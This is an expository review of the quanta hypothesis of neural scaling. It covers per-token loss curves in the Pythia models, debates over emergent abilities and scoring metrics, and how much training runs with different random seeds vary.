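# Searching for discrete skill quanta inside trained language models

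## The quanta hypothesis and its predictions for language models

The quanta hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how language models improve as they get larger and train on more text. It holds that a model acquires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list or completing a stock phrase, and that at any moment it either has a given one or lacks it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and named each unit a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. Engineers also use "quantization" in an unrelated sense, for storing a network's numbers at low precision.

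The hypothesis would explain how language models' prediction error, averaged over a large body of text, can fall smoothly and predictably with scale even though a larger model sometimes succeeds at a particular task where every smaller one failed. If scale adds quanta one by one, and each matters for only a small share of the text, the average error can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues drew two further consequences, both of which depend on the quanta being real. Anyone who could list a model's quanta would in principle understand the whole network, and anyone who could estimate how often a future skill would help with prediction could forecast when models will acquire it.

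### Loss, scale and the Pythia models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The standard measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit (0.69 nats) on that token. A probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

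Developers usually report a language model's mean loss over millions of tokens. The search for quanta depends on the per-token loss, which is the model's error on one token in one document.

Mean loss tends to follow a power law in the number of parameters, N. The reducible loss, L(N) − L∞, is proportional to N^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that would remain at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. Under this law, multiplying N by a given factor always shrinks the reducible loss by the same proportion, whatever the model's initial size. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and the number of training steps, where a step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. A plot of loss against any of these quantities is a scaling curve.

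To study what underlies such a curve, researchers need models that differ in little but size, together with checkpoints, saved copies of a model's weights at successive points in training. Much of the work on quanta has used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. They trained each model on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English documents, at roughly 2 million tokens per step. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one after every thousandth step up to the end at step 143,000. The group also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. These models are small and weak by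 the standards of 2026, but researchers can inspect their training data and their whole training history.

The parameter counts in the models' names include the embedding tables, which convert between tokens and the vectors the network computes with. Scaling studies often leave these tables out of their counts. Without them, the "70M" Pythia model has only about 19 million parameters, so the 19-million-parameter Pythia in some papers is the same network.

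The original suite has only one training run per size, which is a weakness when searching for sudden jumps. A number called the seed determines a run's random initial weights and the random order of its training documents. If loss on some token falls sharply between two model sizes, the larger model may just have had a lucky seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check this by adding nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These runs keep the same settings and source text but change the initial weights and how the documents are grouped into batches.

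### Three conjectures

Michaud and colleagues described the hypothesis as three informal conjectures. One, about discreteness, is that many prediction problems break down into a countable list of computations, facts and skills. On this view, a model has each item wholly or not at all, and the items it has determine how well it performs.

The hypothesis also predicts that a well-trained network should acquire quanta in order of how much they reduce loss, which the paper calls the Q Sequence. A larger model, or one trained on more data, gets further down the same list. This is a strong claim because it rules out a large model abandoning a small model's methods and solving the same problems in some other way.

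The remaining conjecture is that the use frequencies of quanta follow a power law, where a quantum's use frequency is the fraction of tokens in the training text on which it improves the prediction. A few quanta would then help very often, and very many would help only rarely.

One of the conjectures can be false while the others are true, so testing one provides little evidence about the others. For example, a model might learn in discrete units, but in an order that depends more on difficulty than on frequency. Or it might master common patterns before rare ones while improving smoothly on all of them.

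Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms from genetics to connect quanta with the loss on actual tokens. A monogenic trait, such as cystic fibrosis, depends on a single gene, while a polygenic trait depends on many. By analogy, predicting a monogenic token depends on a single quantum, so the loss on that token should drop once, when the model acquires the quantum. Predicting a polygenic token depends on several quanta, so its loss should fall in several steps, which look like a smooth slope if they are many and small. The derivation that follows treats every token as monogenic to make the sum easy, although Michaud and colleagues did not believe this was true of natural text.

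### From use frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The use frequency of the k-th is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that the tokens relying on a quantum have an average loss of b before the model learns it and a lower loss of a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a mean loss of

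Lₙ = a (p₁ + … + pₙ) + b (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Because the frequencies add up to 1, this equals

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second is the penalty for everything still missing, and it depends only on the combined frequency of the unlearned quanta. An integral approximates that sum well: the area under k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. Hence

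Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

and the reducible loss is a power law in the number of quanta learned. The exponent is one less than the exponent of the frequencies, because adding up a power-law tail lowers the power by one.

The result depends little on the assumption of equal losses. Suppose instead that the loss is −log pₖ for an unlearned quantum and zero for a learned one. A model that ignores context and guesses from overall token frequencies would have a loss of −log pₖ. The result then gains an extra term in n^(−α) log n, which bends the curve slightly and matters less as n grows.

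For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. The most common quantum would help on roughly 8% of tokens and the thousandth on about one token in 22,000. A model with the first thousand quanta would still have a little over half of the original reducible loss, and a model with the first million would have about 30%. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from skills that are rarely needed. This makes any search harder, because a sample of ten thousand tokens would more likely than not contain no example of the thousandth quantum.

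The formula is in terms of n, which nobody can observe. To derive measurable scaling curves from it, Michaud and colleagues added an assumption about what limits n in each case.

For parameter scaling, they assumed that every quantum takes up C parameters. A network of N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and the reducible loss scales as N^(−α). Equal sizes are a convenience here too. *Olmo Hybrid*, a 2026 paper on a language model with a mixed architecture, uses the same theory and includes a proof that the number of parameters can vary at random from skill to skill without changing the exponent α, as long as the sizes are independent and share a mean. Only the constant in front changes.

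The prediction for data assumes that a network must see some threshold number τ of examples that require a quantum before it learns that quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that require quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D·pₙ = τ. Since pₙ is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss scales as D^(−α/(α+1)). The loss therefore falls more slowly with data than with parameters. With α = 0.083, the data exponent is 0.077, and halving the reducible loss takes about 8,500 times as much text.

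A different argument gives the same exponent for training steps. In a single pass through fresh text, a rare quantum contributes to few of the gradients, which determine the direction in which each weight moves. If the time to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/pₖ, then S steps are enough to learn about S^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and the exponent is again α/(α+1).

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had earlier made a version of the data half of this argument without neural networks, by analysing a learner that only memorises. The learner meets items at random, each with a fixed label, and answers correctly if it has seen the item before. After D examples its expected error is the sum over items of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^D, where θᵢ is the frequency of item i. Each term is the chance that the item comes up now times the chance that it never came up earlier. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent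 α+1, the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), as above. Hutter also showed that a finite set of equally common items gives exponential decay, and that exponentially falling frequencies give an error of about 1/D, far steeper than the curves of real networks. In this family of models, the slow decline seen in practice requires a heavy tail of rare items. Michaud and colleagues replaced Hutter's single sighting with the threshold τ, which makes the curve less noisy from run to run, and added the argument about parameters.

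A power law in mean loss is not evidence for quanta, because other theories produce one too. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives fixed exponents from the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, and from the network's width and depth. Its formula also agrees with the losses of the Pythia models. The simple quanta formula has a known weakness as well, because it lets parameters and data limit the number of quanta independently. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass many times over a small stock of text and found that the penalty for scarce data grows with model size. They proposed a law inspired by the idea of learning skills, but with a soft bottleneck that couples parameters and data. It fitted their results better than either the plain quanta law or the additive Chinchilla formula, which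 gives model size and data separate terms. The quanta hypothesis has therefore produced useful formulas for mean loss, but a good fit to mean loss cannot establish whether discrete skills underlie it.

### A task whose skills are known

Before turning to language, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the quanta exist by construction. It is based on sparse parity, a task in which a network receives a string of random bits and must report whether a certain few of them contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which bits matter. The task is all-or-nothing. A network that has identified only two of three relevant bits can do no better than chance, because the third flips the answer half the time.

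Their version, multitask sparse parity, combines 500 such problems in one dataset. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects the subtask, which determines which three task bits count. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so subtask i appears in proportion to i^(−1.4). The most common subtask accounts for about a third of inputs. The rarest is about 6,000 times less common and appears about once in each training batch of 20,000.

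The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Their mean loss fell smoothly, close to a power law, as width, training steps or training set size increased. On each individual subtask, however, loss stayed flat, dropped steeply, and then flattened again near zero. These drops came at different points for different subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and together produced the smooth mean curve. The order was noisier when width varied than when data did, possibly because the random initial weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

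If the hypothesis holds for language models, they should show the same pattern. Even in this experiment, though, the measured exponents differed from the predicted ones. The theory predicted that learning time would be proportional to 1/p, so a subtask ten times as common would take a tenth of the time. The measured time was proportional to p^(−0.81), which makes the more common subtask only about six and a half times as fast to learn. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Part of this gap comes from the difference in learning times, since using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35. Some of the remainder may come from the finite number of subtasks, because with only 500 the error approaches zero sooner than it would with infinitely many.

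The exponents also deviated from the predictions at other values of α. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, and the data exponent was well above its prediction for small α. Michaud and colleagues traced the high data exponent to stopping each run when mean test loss was lowest, which ended training before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned later, the number learned grew with data approximately as the theory predicts. The results therefore supported the mechanism better than the exponents, in a setting designed to suit the mechanism. Exponents measured on natural text, where nobody knows the true list of skills, deserve correspondingly wide margins of error.

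### Sudden on the outside, gradual within

An earlier result on sparse parity complicates the description of quanta as "discrete". Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on single parity problems and saw the same long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Their evidence was against the idea that the network searches blindly during the plateau until it finds the right bits. Over a large number of trials, no run finished far ahead of the rest, as a lucky run would in some blind searches. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which random examples the network then saw.

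In Barak and colleagues' analysis, the average gradient is slightly different from the outset for the weights attached to the relevant bits than for the others, and each training step adds to the difference. The loss stays near the level of guessing at first, because a weak preference for the right bits hardly improves the answers, and then collapses once the preference is strong enough. The earlier progress is visible in internal measures, such as the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. For one idealised network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training time before success.

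Two of the configurations, which used a polynomial activation function and wider hidden layers, showed no plateau. Their error began to fall at once and in a nearly straight line, so the abruptness depended on the network as well as the skill.

A quantum can therefore have a discrete effect on loss while the weights that implement it change continuously. The 2023 paper gives no formal criterion for whether the discreteness must be in the loss or in the weights, or for how steep a drop must be. The choice of criterion affects what an experiment can show. A drop in loss between two Pythia checkpoints a thousand steps apart might have been gradual at a finer resolution. A drop between two model sizes is a difference between the end states of two separate training runs, so it doesn't show how either network got there.

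Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, have since attempted to define a quantum. A computation is a single unit only if the model acquires it as one coordinated change in what it computes, and each input either requires the unit or does not. Under this definition, the model's function changes discretely but its weights can still drift, which fits the parity results. They assume this discreteness rather than derive it from how networks train. They also revised the rule for the order in which quanta are learned. In their approximation, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. Difficulty depends on what the model can already do, so skills with prerequisites may be learned late even if they are common.

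Their parity experiments illustrate both kinds of token. With 64 independent subtasks of equal difficulty, the fall in mean loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical fall on a single subtask. The network tended to learn more frequent subtasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time (−1 would be a perfect ordering). Another experiment showed the polygenic pattern in its simplest form. Each of 32 subtasks needed two skills, one private to it and one shared by all of them. Loss on a highlighted subtask fell to half a bit when the network learned the private skill, stayed there for a while, and fell again when the network learned the shared one.

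### What to look for in a real model

Language models have no known list of subtasks to check against, so the hypothesis has to be tested through its predictions. The most direct prediction is that at least some tokens are monogenic, with a per-token loss that stays flat, falls abruptly at a certain model size or point in training, and then stays low. Tokens that rely on the same quantum should fall together. The same kind of drop should recur across training runs, though perhaps at different times, since a drop that appears under only one seed is more likely noise. A smooth curve on some other token doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a defender can always call that token polygenic. Michaud and colleagues conceded that if gradual improvement is typical, a theory of smooth learning may be simpler than one in which nearly every token depends on many hidden steps. The hypothesis is supported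 only if abrupt drops are more common or sharper than chance variation between runs would produce.

Researchers should also be able to sort tokens by the quantum they depend on. Some measurement of the network should show whether a model predicts two tokens with the same internal module or with different ones. The tokens should then fall into distinct groups, each sharing a recognisable skill, rather than a continuum that a clustering program can divide anywhere. Even if the quanta were real, heavily polygenic text, in which predicting a single token draws on many quanta, would blur the groups. Induction heads, components that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, give researchers a rare chance to compare such a group with a known mechanism.

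The group sizes provide a numerical test of the hypothesis. They should fall with rank, from largest to smallest, as rank^(−(α+1)), where α is the exponent of the power law by which mean loss falls with model size. If the measured α is 0.083, the slope on logarithmic axes should be −1.083. Agreement between the two measurements would be stronger evidence than either power law alone, because one comes from counting tokens within a single model and the other from comparing the losses of several models.

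Finally, models should learn frequent quanta before rare ones, and in the strict version of the theory a quantum's learning time should be inversely proportional to its use frequency. If a pattern appears more often in the training text, the model should learn it earlier. Use frequency is hard to measure because it counts the tokens on which a skill helps, and a simple count of words or phrases is only a proxy for that. The prediction is also hard to test because the skills that help predict ordinary text differ in difficulty as well as frequency. In multitask sparse parity, every subtask involved exactly three bits, so the subtasks differed only in frequency.

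## Loss on single tokens across model sizes

Michaud and colleagues looked for such drops in seven Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens from the test set of the Pile, so each token has a scaling curve of seven points.

The mean losses of the six smallest models followed a power law, which gave the exponent of 0.083. The largest model departed from this trend, and the fit excludes it. A change that appears only between the two largest models is weaker evidence than one in the middle of the range, since something besides size may have affected the largest model.

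### Where the mean loss comes from

At every size, losses close to zero were by far the most common. Many tokens in a document are easy to predict, such as those that complete a long word. Larger models had near-zero loss on a larger share of the tokens.

These easy tokens contribute very little to the mean. A single token with a loss of 8 bits adds as much as 800 tokens with a loss of 0.01 bits each. To find out which tokens contribute most, Michaud and colleagues multiplied the share of tokens at each loss value by the loss itself, which gives a curve whose area is the mean loss. Most of the area came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on model size. Some of these tokens, such as a stranger's surname, are probably unpredictable for any model. Others presumably depend on skills that the model lacks, but we can't tell the two kinds apart from the loss alone.

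In multitask sparse parity, the synthetic task with 500 known skills, a network's loss is about 1 bit on subtasks it has not learned and close to zero on those it has, so the losses form two groups. The Pythia losses did not form two peaks, which would have been easy evidence for quanta, but this isn't strong evidence that quanta don't exist. Even if every token depended on a single skill, the loss before a model learned that skill would vary from token to token, because rare words are harder to guess than common ones. The loss after learning it would vary too. Pooling millions of tokens with different losses before and after learning could fill in the gap between the peaks.

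### Cliffs, staircases and slopes

The curves for individual tokens are more informative. Michaud and colleagues inspected many of them and published examples of two extremes. On some tokens, the loss stayed high through several model sizes, dropped between two neighbouring sizes and stayed low. On others, it declined a little with every increase in size. Most tokens improved at several sizes, so under the hypothesis most are polygenic. The group described a spectrum between the extremes but did not count how many tokens fell at different points along it.

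A small calculation shows how discrete skills could produce all of these shapes. Suppose that the loss on a token falls from 6 bits to zero across seven model sizes, and that every quantum the token depends on removes an equal part of it. A lone quantum removes all 6 bits at once. If there are three, each removes 2 bits, which quadruples the probability of the correct token. If there are fifty, each removes 0.12 bits and raises the probability by about 9%. With the acquisitions spread out over the range of sizes, the losses in bits might be:

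| Quanta | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fifty | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The last row appears to decline smoothly, although every underlying change is a jump. At every point, it differs by less than 0.05 bits from the curve for a token with six quanta, one acquired at each increase in size. Seven sizes are therefore too few to tell six quanta from fifty.

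A sharp drop in loss between two model sizes can come from one new skill or from several. If a model acquires all three quanta between the third and fourth sizes, the curve is identical to the one for a single quantum. This is quite likely if the theory is right. The Pythia range covers a factor of about 340 in six increases, so each model is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before. If the number of quanta is proportional to the number of parameters, each model has also learned 2.6 times as many quanta, and the next smaller model lacked most of them.

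Michaud and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. Performance rises steadily with scale on some tasks and jumps on others. In their account, performance rises steadily if the quanta a task needs are far apart in the order of learning, and it jumps if the task needs only one quantum or several that are close together.

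### What could count against the hypothesis

A defender of the hypothesis can assign one or more quanta to each of the six gaps between model sizes and attribute any rise in loss to noise, so no single token's loss curve can contradict it. A sharp drop doesn't confirm the hypothesis either, since the drop may be due to the random seed.

The 2023 paper noted that dividing tokens into monogenic and polygenic assumes that quanta exist. It added that there might be no underlying discreteness, or that larger networks might learn entirely different things instead of adding to what smaller ones learn. Michaud acknowledged in a January 2026 essay that no clean experiment would falsify the hypothesis.

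Polygenicity can be tested when the skills are known in advance. In the experiment by Minniti and colleagues in which each subtask needed two skills, the correct answer was 0 only if a private parity and a shared parity were both 1. If a network has learned only the private parity, it has zero loss when that parity is 0, which is half the time, because the answer must be 1. When the private parity is 1, the answer depends entirely on the shared parity, so the network can only guess, and its loss is 1 bit. The average is half a bit, which is where the observed loss paused. A pause at 0.8 bits, or no pause at all, would have been evidence against the two-skill explanation. Minniti and colleagues have not yet applied their framework to natural language, and nobody can predict how many steps to expect for an ordinary sentence or how high each should be.

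A smooth loss curve does not rule out learning in steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated per-token loss into components and found breakthroughs at points in training where the token's total loss changed smoothly. But the hypothesis still needs evidence beyond the curves it is supposed to explain, such as evidence from inside the network that tokens which improve together share a quantum.

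### Whether jumps come from the way researchers keep score

Much of the interest in sudden learning came from benchmark results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability could be a quantum, or a small group of quanta, that a model acquires at a certain size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mainly from the metric. Many multiple-choice tests award a point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. A model that gives the correct option 40% and a wrong one 41% scores zero. A slightly larger model with the two figures reversed gets full marks, although its probability for the correct option is only one percentage point higher.

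Tests that require a whole answer to match exactly have a similar effect. If a model predicts each token of a five-token answer correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, p⁵ rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, so no ability seems to appear suddenly by this measure.

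Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. With a larger set of test questions, the small models scored above chance even on accuracy. They had appeared to score zero only because the original tests had too few questions. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent occurred under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

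Critics have since questioned whether the replacement metrics are fair. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724. The answer is off by 7,000, but token edit distance counts only one mistake. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where performance remained discontinuous under other metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve only after the model's general loss on text fell below a certain level. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had found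 that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models on BIG-Bench tasks, so the choice of metric seems to explain some jumps and not others.

The objection has less force against the per-token curves. Cross-entropy loss has no pass threshold, and raising the probability of the correct token from 40% to 41% lowers the loss by less than 0.04 bits. A fall from 6 bits to zero between two model sizes therefore can't be an artefact of a threshold. The objection's arithmetic also depends on loss falling smoothly on the tokens in question. There is good evidence that average loss falls smoothly, but the dispute is about whether loss on individual tokens does too.

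However, whether a model appears to learn something abruptly depends on the unit, even when choosing between continuous units such as loss and probability. If the probability of a token rises from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and 100% over four model sizes, its loss falls in a straight line, by about 3.3 bits each time. A plot of the probability stays almost flat until the last step and then jumps.

Continuous metrics can also mislead in the opposite way, by improving steadily while a particular ability is still missing. Michaud's 2026 essay describes a figure from the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper that plots the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers separately on multiple-choice tasks. The models first spread probability over all the listed answers and only later favoured the right one. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.1%. A larger one has learned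 that the reply must be one of these letters and gives each 25%. Loss on the correct letter has fallen from 10 bits to 2, but the model is still guessing. Only the remaining 2 bits concern the subject of the question. A researcher who saw only the loss might conclude that the ability had been improving all along, when most of the decline came from learning the format of the test.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found related behaviour in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. As training compute increased, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options typically rose together. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured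 the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, that proportion fell to 40%. The models' ability to tell the correct answer from the other options thus improved much less regularly with compute than the probability they gave the correct answer overall.

That result fits the idea that predicting an answer token takes more than one skill, but it doesn't show that models learn any of those skills suddenly. A high correlation can't distinguish sudden from gradual learning, because even a curve with a single step halfway along has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with compute and would count among the regular 90%.

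### Token curves from newer models

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent study of loss on single tokens across model sizes. For the model-size experiments, the researchers trained 60 model variants of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, adjusting the architecture and training settings to get near-optimal results at each scale. They used mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so they measured size by computation per token, M.

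They then fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

ℓ(M) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(M − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here ℓ_post is the loss after the drop, Δ the height of the drop, τ the model size at its midpoint, and λ its steepness. The middle 80% of the drop spans about 4.4/λ in M.

The midpoints τ had a heavy-tailed distribution, and the tokens in the tail improved only in the larger models. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average drop shape and kept only the differences in timing. This simplified version still closely reproduced the rate at which mean loss fell with model size. The shape of the scaling curve therefore depended mostly on how many tokens improved at each size, and little on how each one improved. This is the mechanism the quanta hypothesis proposes, measured on ordinary text and on models with a more modern design than Pythia.

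It is weaker evidence that the individual drops are discrete. A sigmoid has exactly one drop, so a token that improves in three stages still gets a single midpoint. With a small λ, the same formula describes a gentle slope. Agreement with the mean is a lenient test of the fits because errors on different tokens can cancel. Wang and colleagues presented the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data and did not claim that learning follows it exactly. They argued against a smooth alternative, in which the loss on each token follows its own power law, because the individual curves had plateaus before and after the main decline. But their examples were curves over training steps, not over model sizes.

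Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into four groups: learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned. The groups depend on when the main drop in loss occurs, so we can't tell from their sizes how many tokens have one drop and how many have several. The main evidence on that question is still the 2023 inspection of the Pythia curves. To compare the possibilities directly, one could fit one-step, several-step and smooth curves to the same tokens and check which best predicts the loss at model sizes left out of the fit.

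## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

The cliffs that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023 came from about 10 million tokens, with a single training run at each model size. Naomi Saphra, a language-model researcher and a co-author of PolyPythias, objected that with so many tokens, chance alone could produce many cliffs. If chance produces a cliff-shaped curve on one token in 10,000, it produces about 1,000 of them in 10 million, enough to fill a page with convincing examples.

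Suppose that loss on some token declines steadily with model size, averaging 6, 3 and 0.3 bits over many runs at three successive sizes. If the one middle-sized model happens to do badly on this token and ends at 5.5 bits, the measured losses are 6, 5.5 and 0.3 bits, which looks like a sudden drop between the last two sizes. Selecting tokens for that shape also selects tokens on which the middle model happened to do badly, so a retrained middle model should on average do better on them.

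### Retraining the 160M model

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud selected tokens whose loss differed by less than 1 bit between the original 70M and 160M Pythia models but was below 0.5 bits at 410M. The probabilities that the two smaller models gave the correct token therefore differed by less than a factor of two, while the 410M model gave it more than 70%. Michaud then looked at the same tokens in 160M models trained with other seeds.

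On many of these tokens, other 160M models had made partial progress, and the amount depended on the seed, so the abrupt changes there were at least partly luck. On some tokens, however, the change stayed discrete in every available seed.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many tokens survive. If a token has an even chance of showing partial progress in any one run, there is a 1 in 512 chance that it shows none in nine further runs. Among a thousand such tokens, about two would survive by chance. The check also can't exclude a gradual decline between 160M and 410M, because no Pythia model lies between those sizes. Repeated runs exist for only the three smallest of the seven models in the 2023 curves, so they can't be used to check cliffs at larger sizes.

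### How much the runs differ

PolyPythias and the original Pythia models together make fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the runs mostly agreed on average scores. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which had spikes in training loss and lower accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these two models' predictions were far from those of the other 410M runs. A study of 410M seeds that includes these two runs will overstate ordinary variation.

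Runs agreed much less on individual answers than on average scores. Van der Wal's group measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 63%, even if their overall scores are the same.

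Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds and measured how far apart two runs' next-token probabilities were at each of 4,662 tokens from the Pile. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the runs became less alike even though all of them were improving. Runs of the larger models then slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest finished about as far apart as they had been before training. On rare tokens, the runs finished further apart than they began.

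Runs with different seeds agreed closely on tokens that they had learned to predict almost perfectly, and much less on tokens with a final loss of 1 bit or more. The loss on a token is several bits just before it drops sharply, so large differences between seeds are normal at that point. But an average distance can't show whether the runs differ by degrees or some have a skill that others lack.

It is also unclear how much of the variation comes from the initial weights and how much from the data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave one 160M model a preference for an animal, trained a second model on number sequences that the first had generated, and checked whether the second picked up the preference. When the two models shared initial weights but not data order, the second model beat every control in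 47% of runs. When they shared data order but not initial weights, it did so in 16%. This suggests that initial weights have the more lasting effect, as they did in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, but passing on a preference is very different from learning a particular skill.

### One hump or several

Hundreds of runs at a single model size would provide a much better test than ten. The test would compare the loss on one token across all the runs. If predicting that token depends on one quantum, the losses should cluster around two values, a low one for the runs that learned it and a high one for the rest. If models learn to predict the token gradually, random differences between runs should spread the losses broadly around a single value. The test only works at a model size where some runs learn the quantum and others don't.

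Polygenic tokens complicate this. Suppose again that a token starts at 6 bits, and that each run has an even, independent chance of learning each quantum the token needs. With three quanta worth 2 bits each, the losses cluster at 0, 2, 4 and 6 bits, with an eighth of the runs at each end and three eighths at each middle value. With fifty quanta worth 0.12 bits each, about two thirds of the runs fall within 0.4 bits of the average, forming a single hump that looks just like the one gradual learning would produce.

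A single peak in the distribution across runs is therefore compatible with the quanta hypothesis. Separate peaks are harder to explain without something like quanta, but they could also come from continuous learning. If a skill improves continuously but quickly, and some runs start learning it much later than others, few runs will be halfway through when training stops.

### Experiments with hundreds of runs

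Zhao, Qin, Saphra and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated training runs with different seeds, mostly on small models and artificial tasks. In one experiment they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed. Once the models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group.

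As model size increased further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size would probably see a jump, but where it appeared would depend on luck. On a similar counting task, one seed gave a sudden jump with size and another gave nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings. Using the same seed at every size doesn't remove this variation, because it produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes.

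This matters for the Pythia curves even if the skills behind them are discrete. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes, 0% at smaller sizes and 100% at larger ones. With one run per size, a series has a single cliff 80% of the time, but the cliff can fall in any of four places. The other 20% of the time, the skill appears, disappears at a larger size and then returns. A cliff in one series of models is therefore poor evidence of the size at which a skill becomes learnable.

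To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues also took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems, and the runs still formed clusters. But the addition and counting tests both used longer problems than the models had trained on. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had seen, but all of them failed at twice the maximum training length. The quanta hypothesis is about skills that reduce loss on the training distribution, and models with equally low training loss can differ on longer problems.

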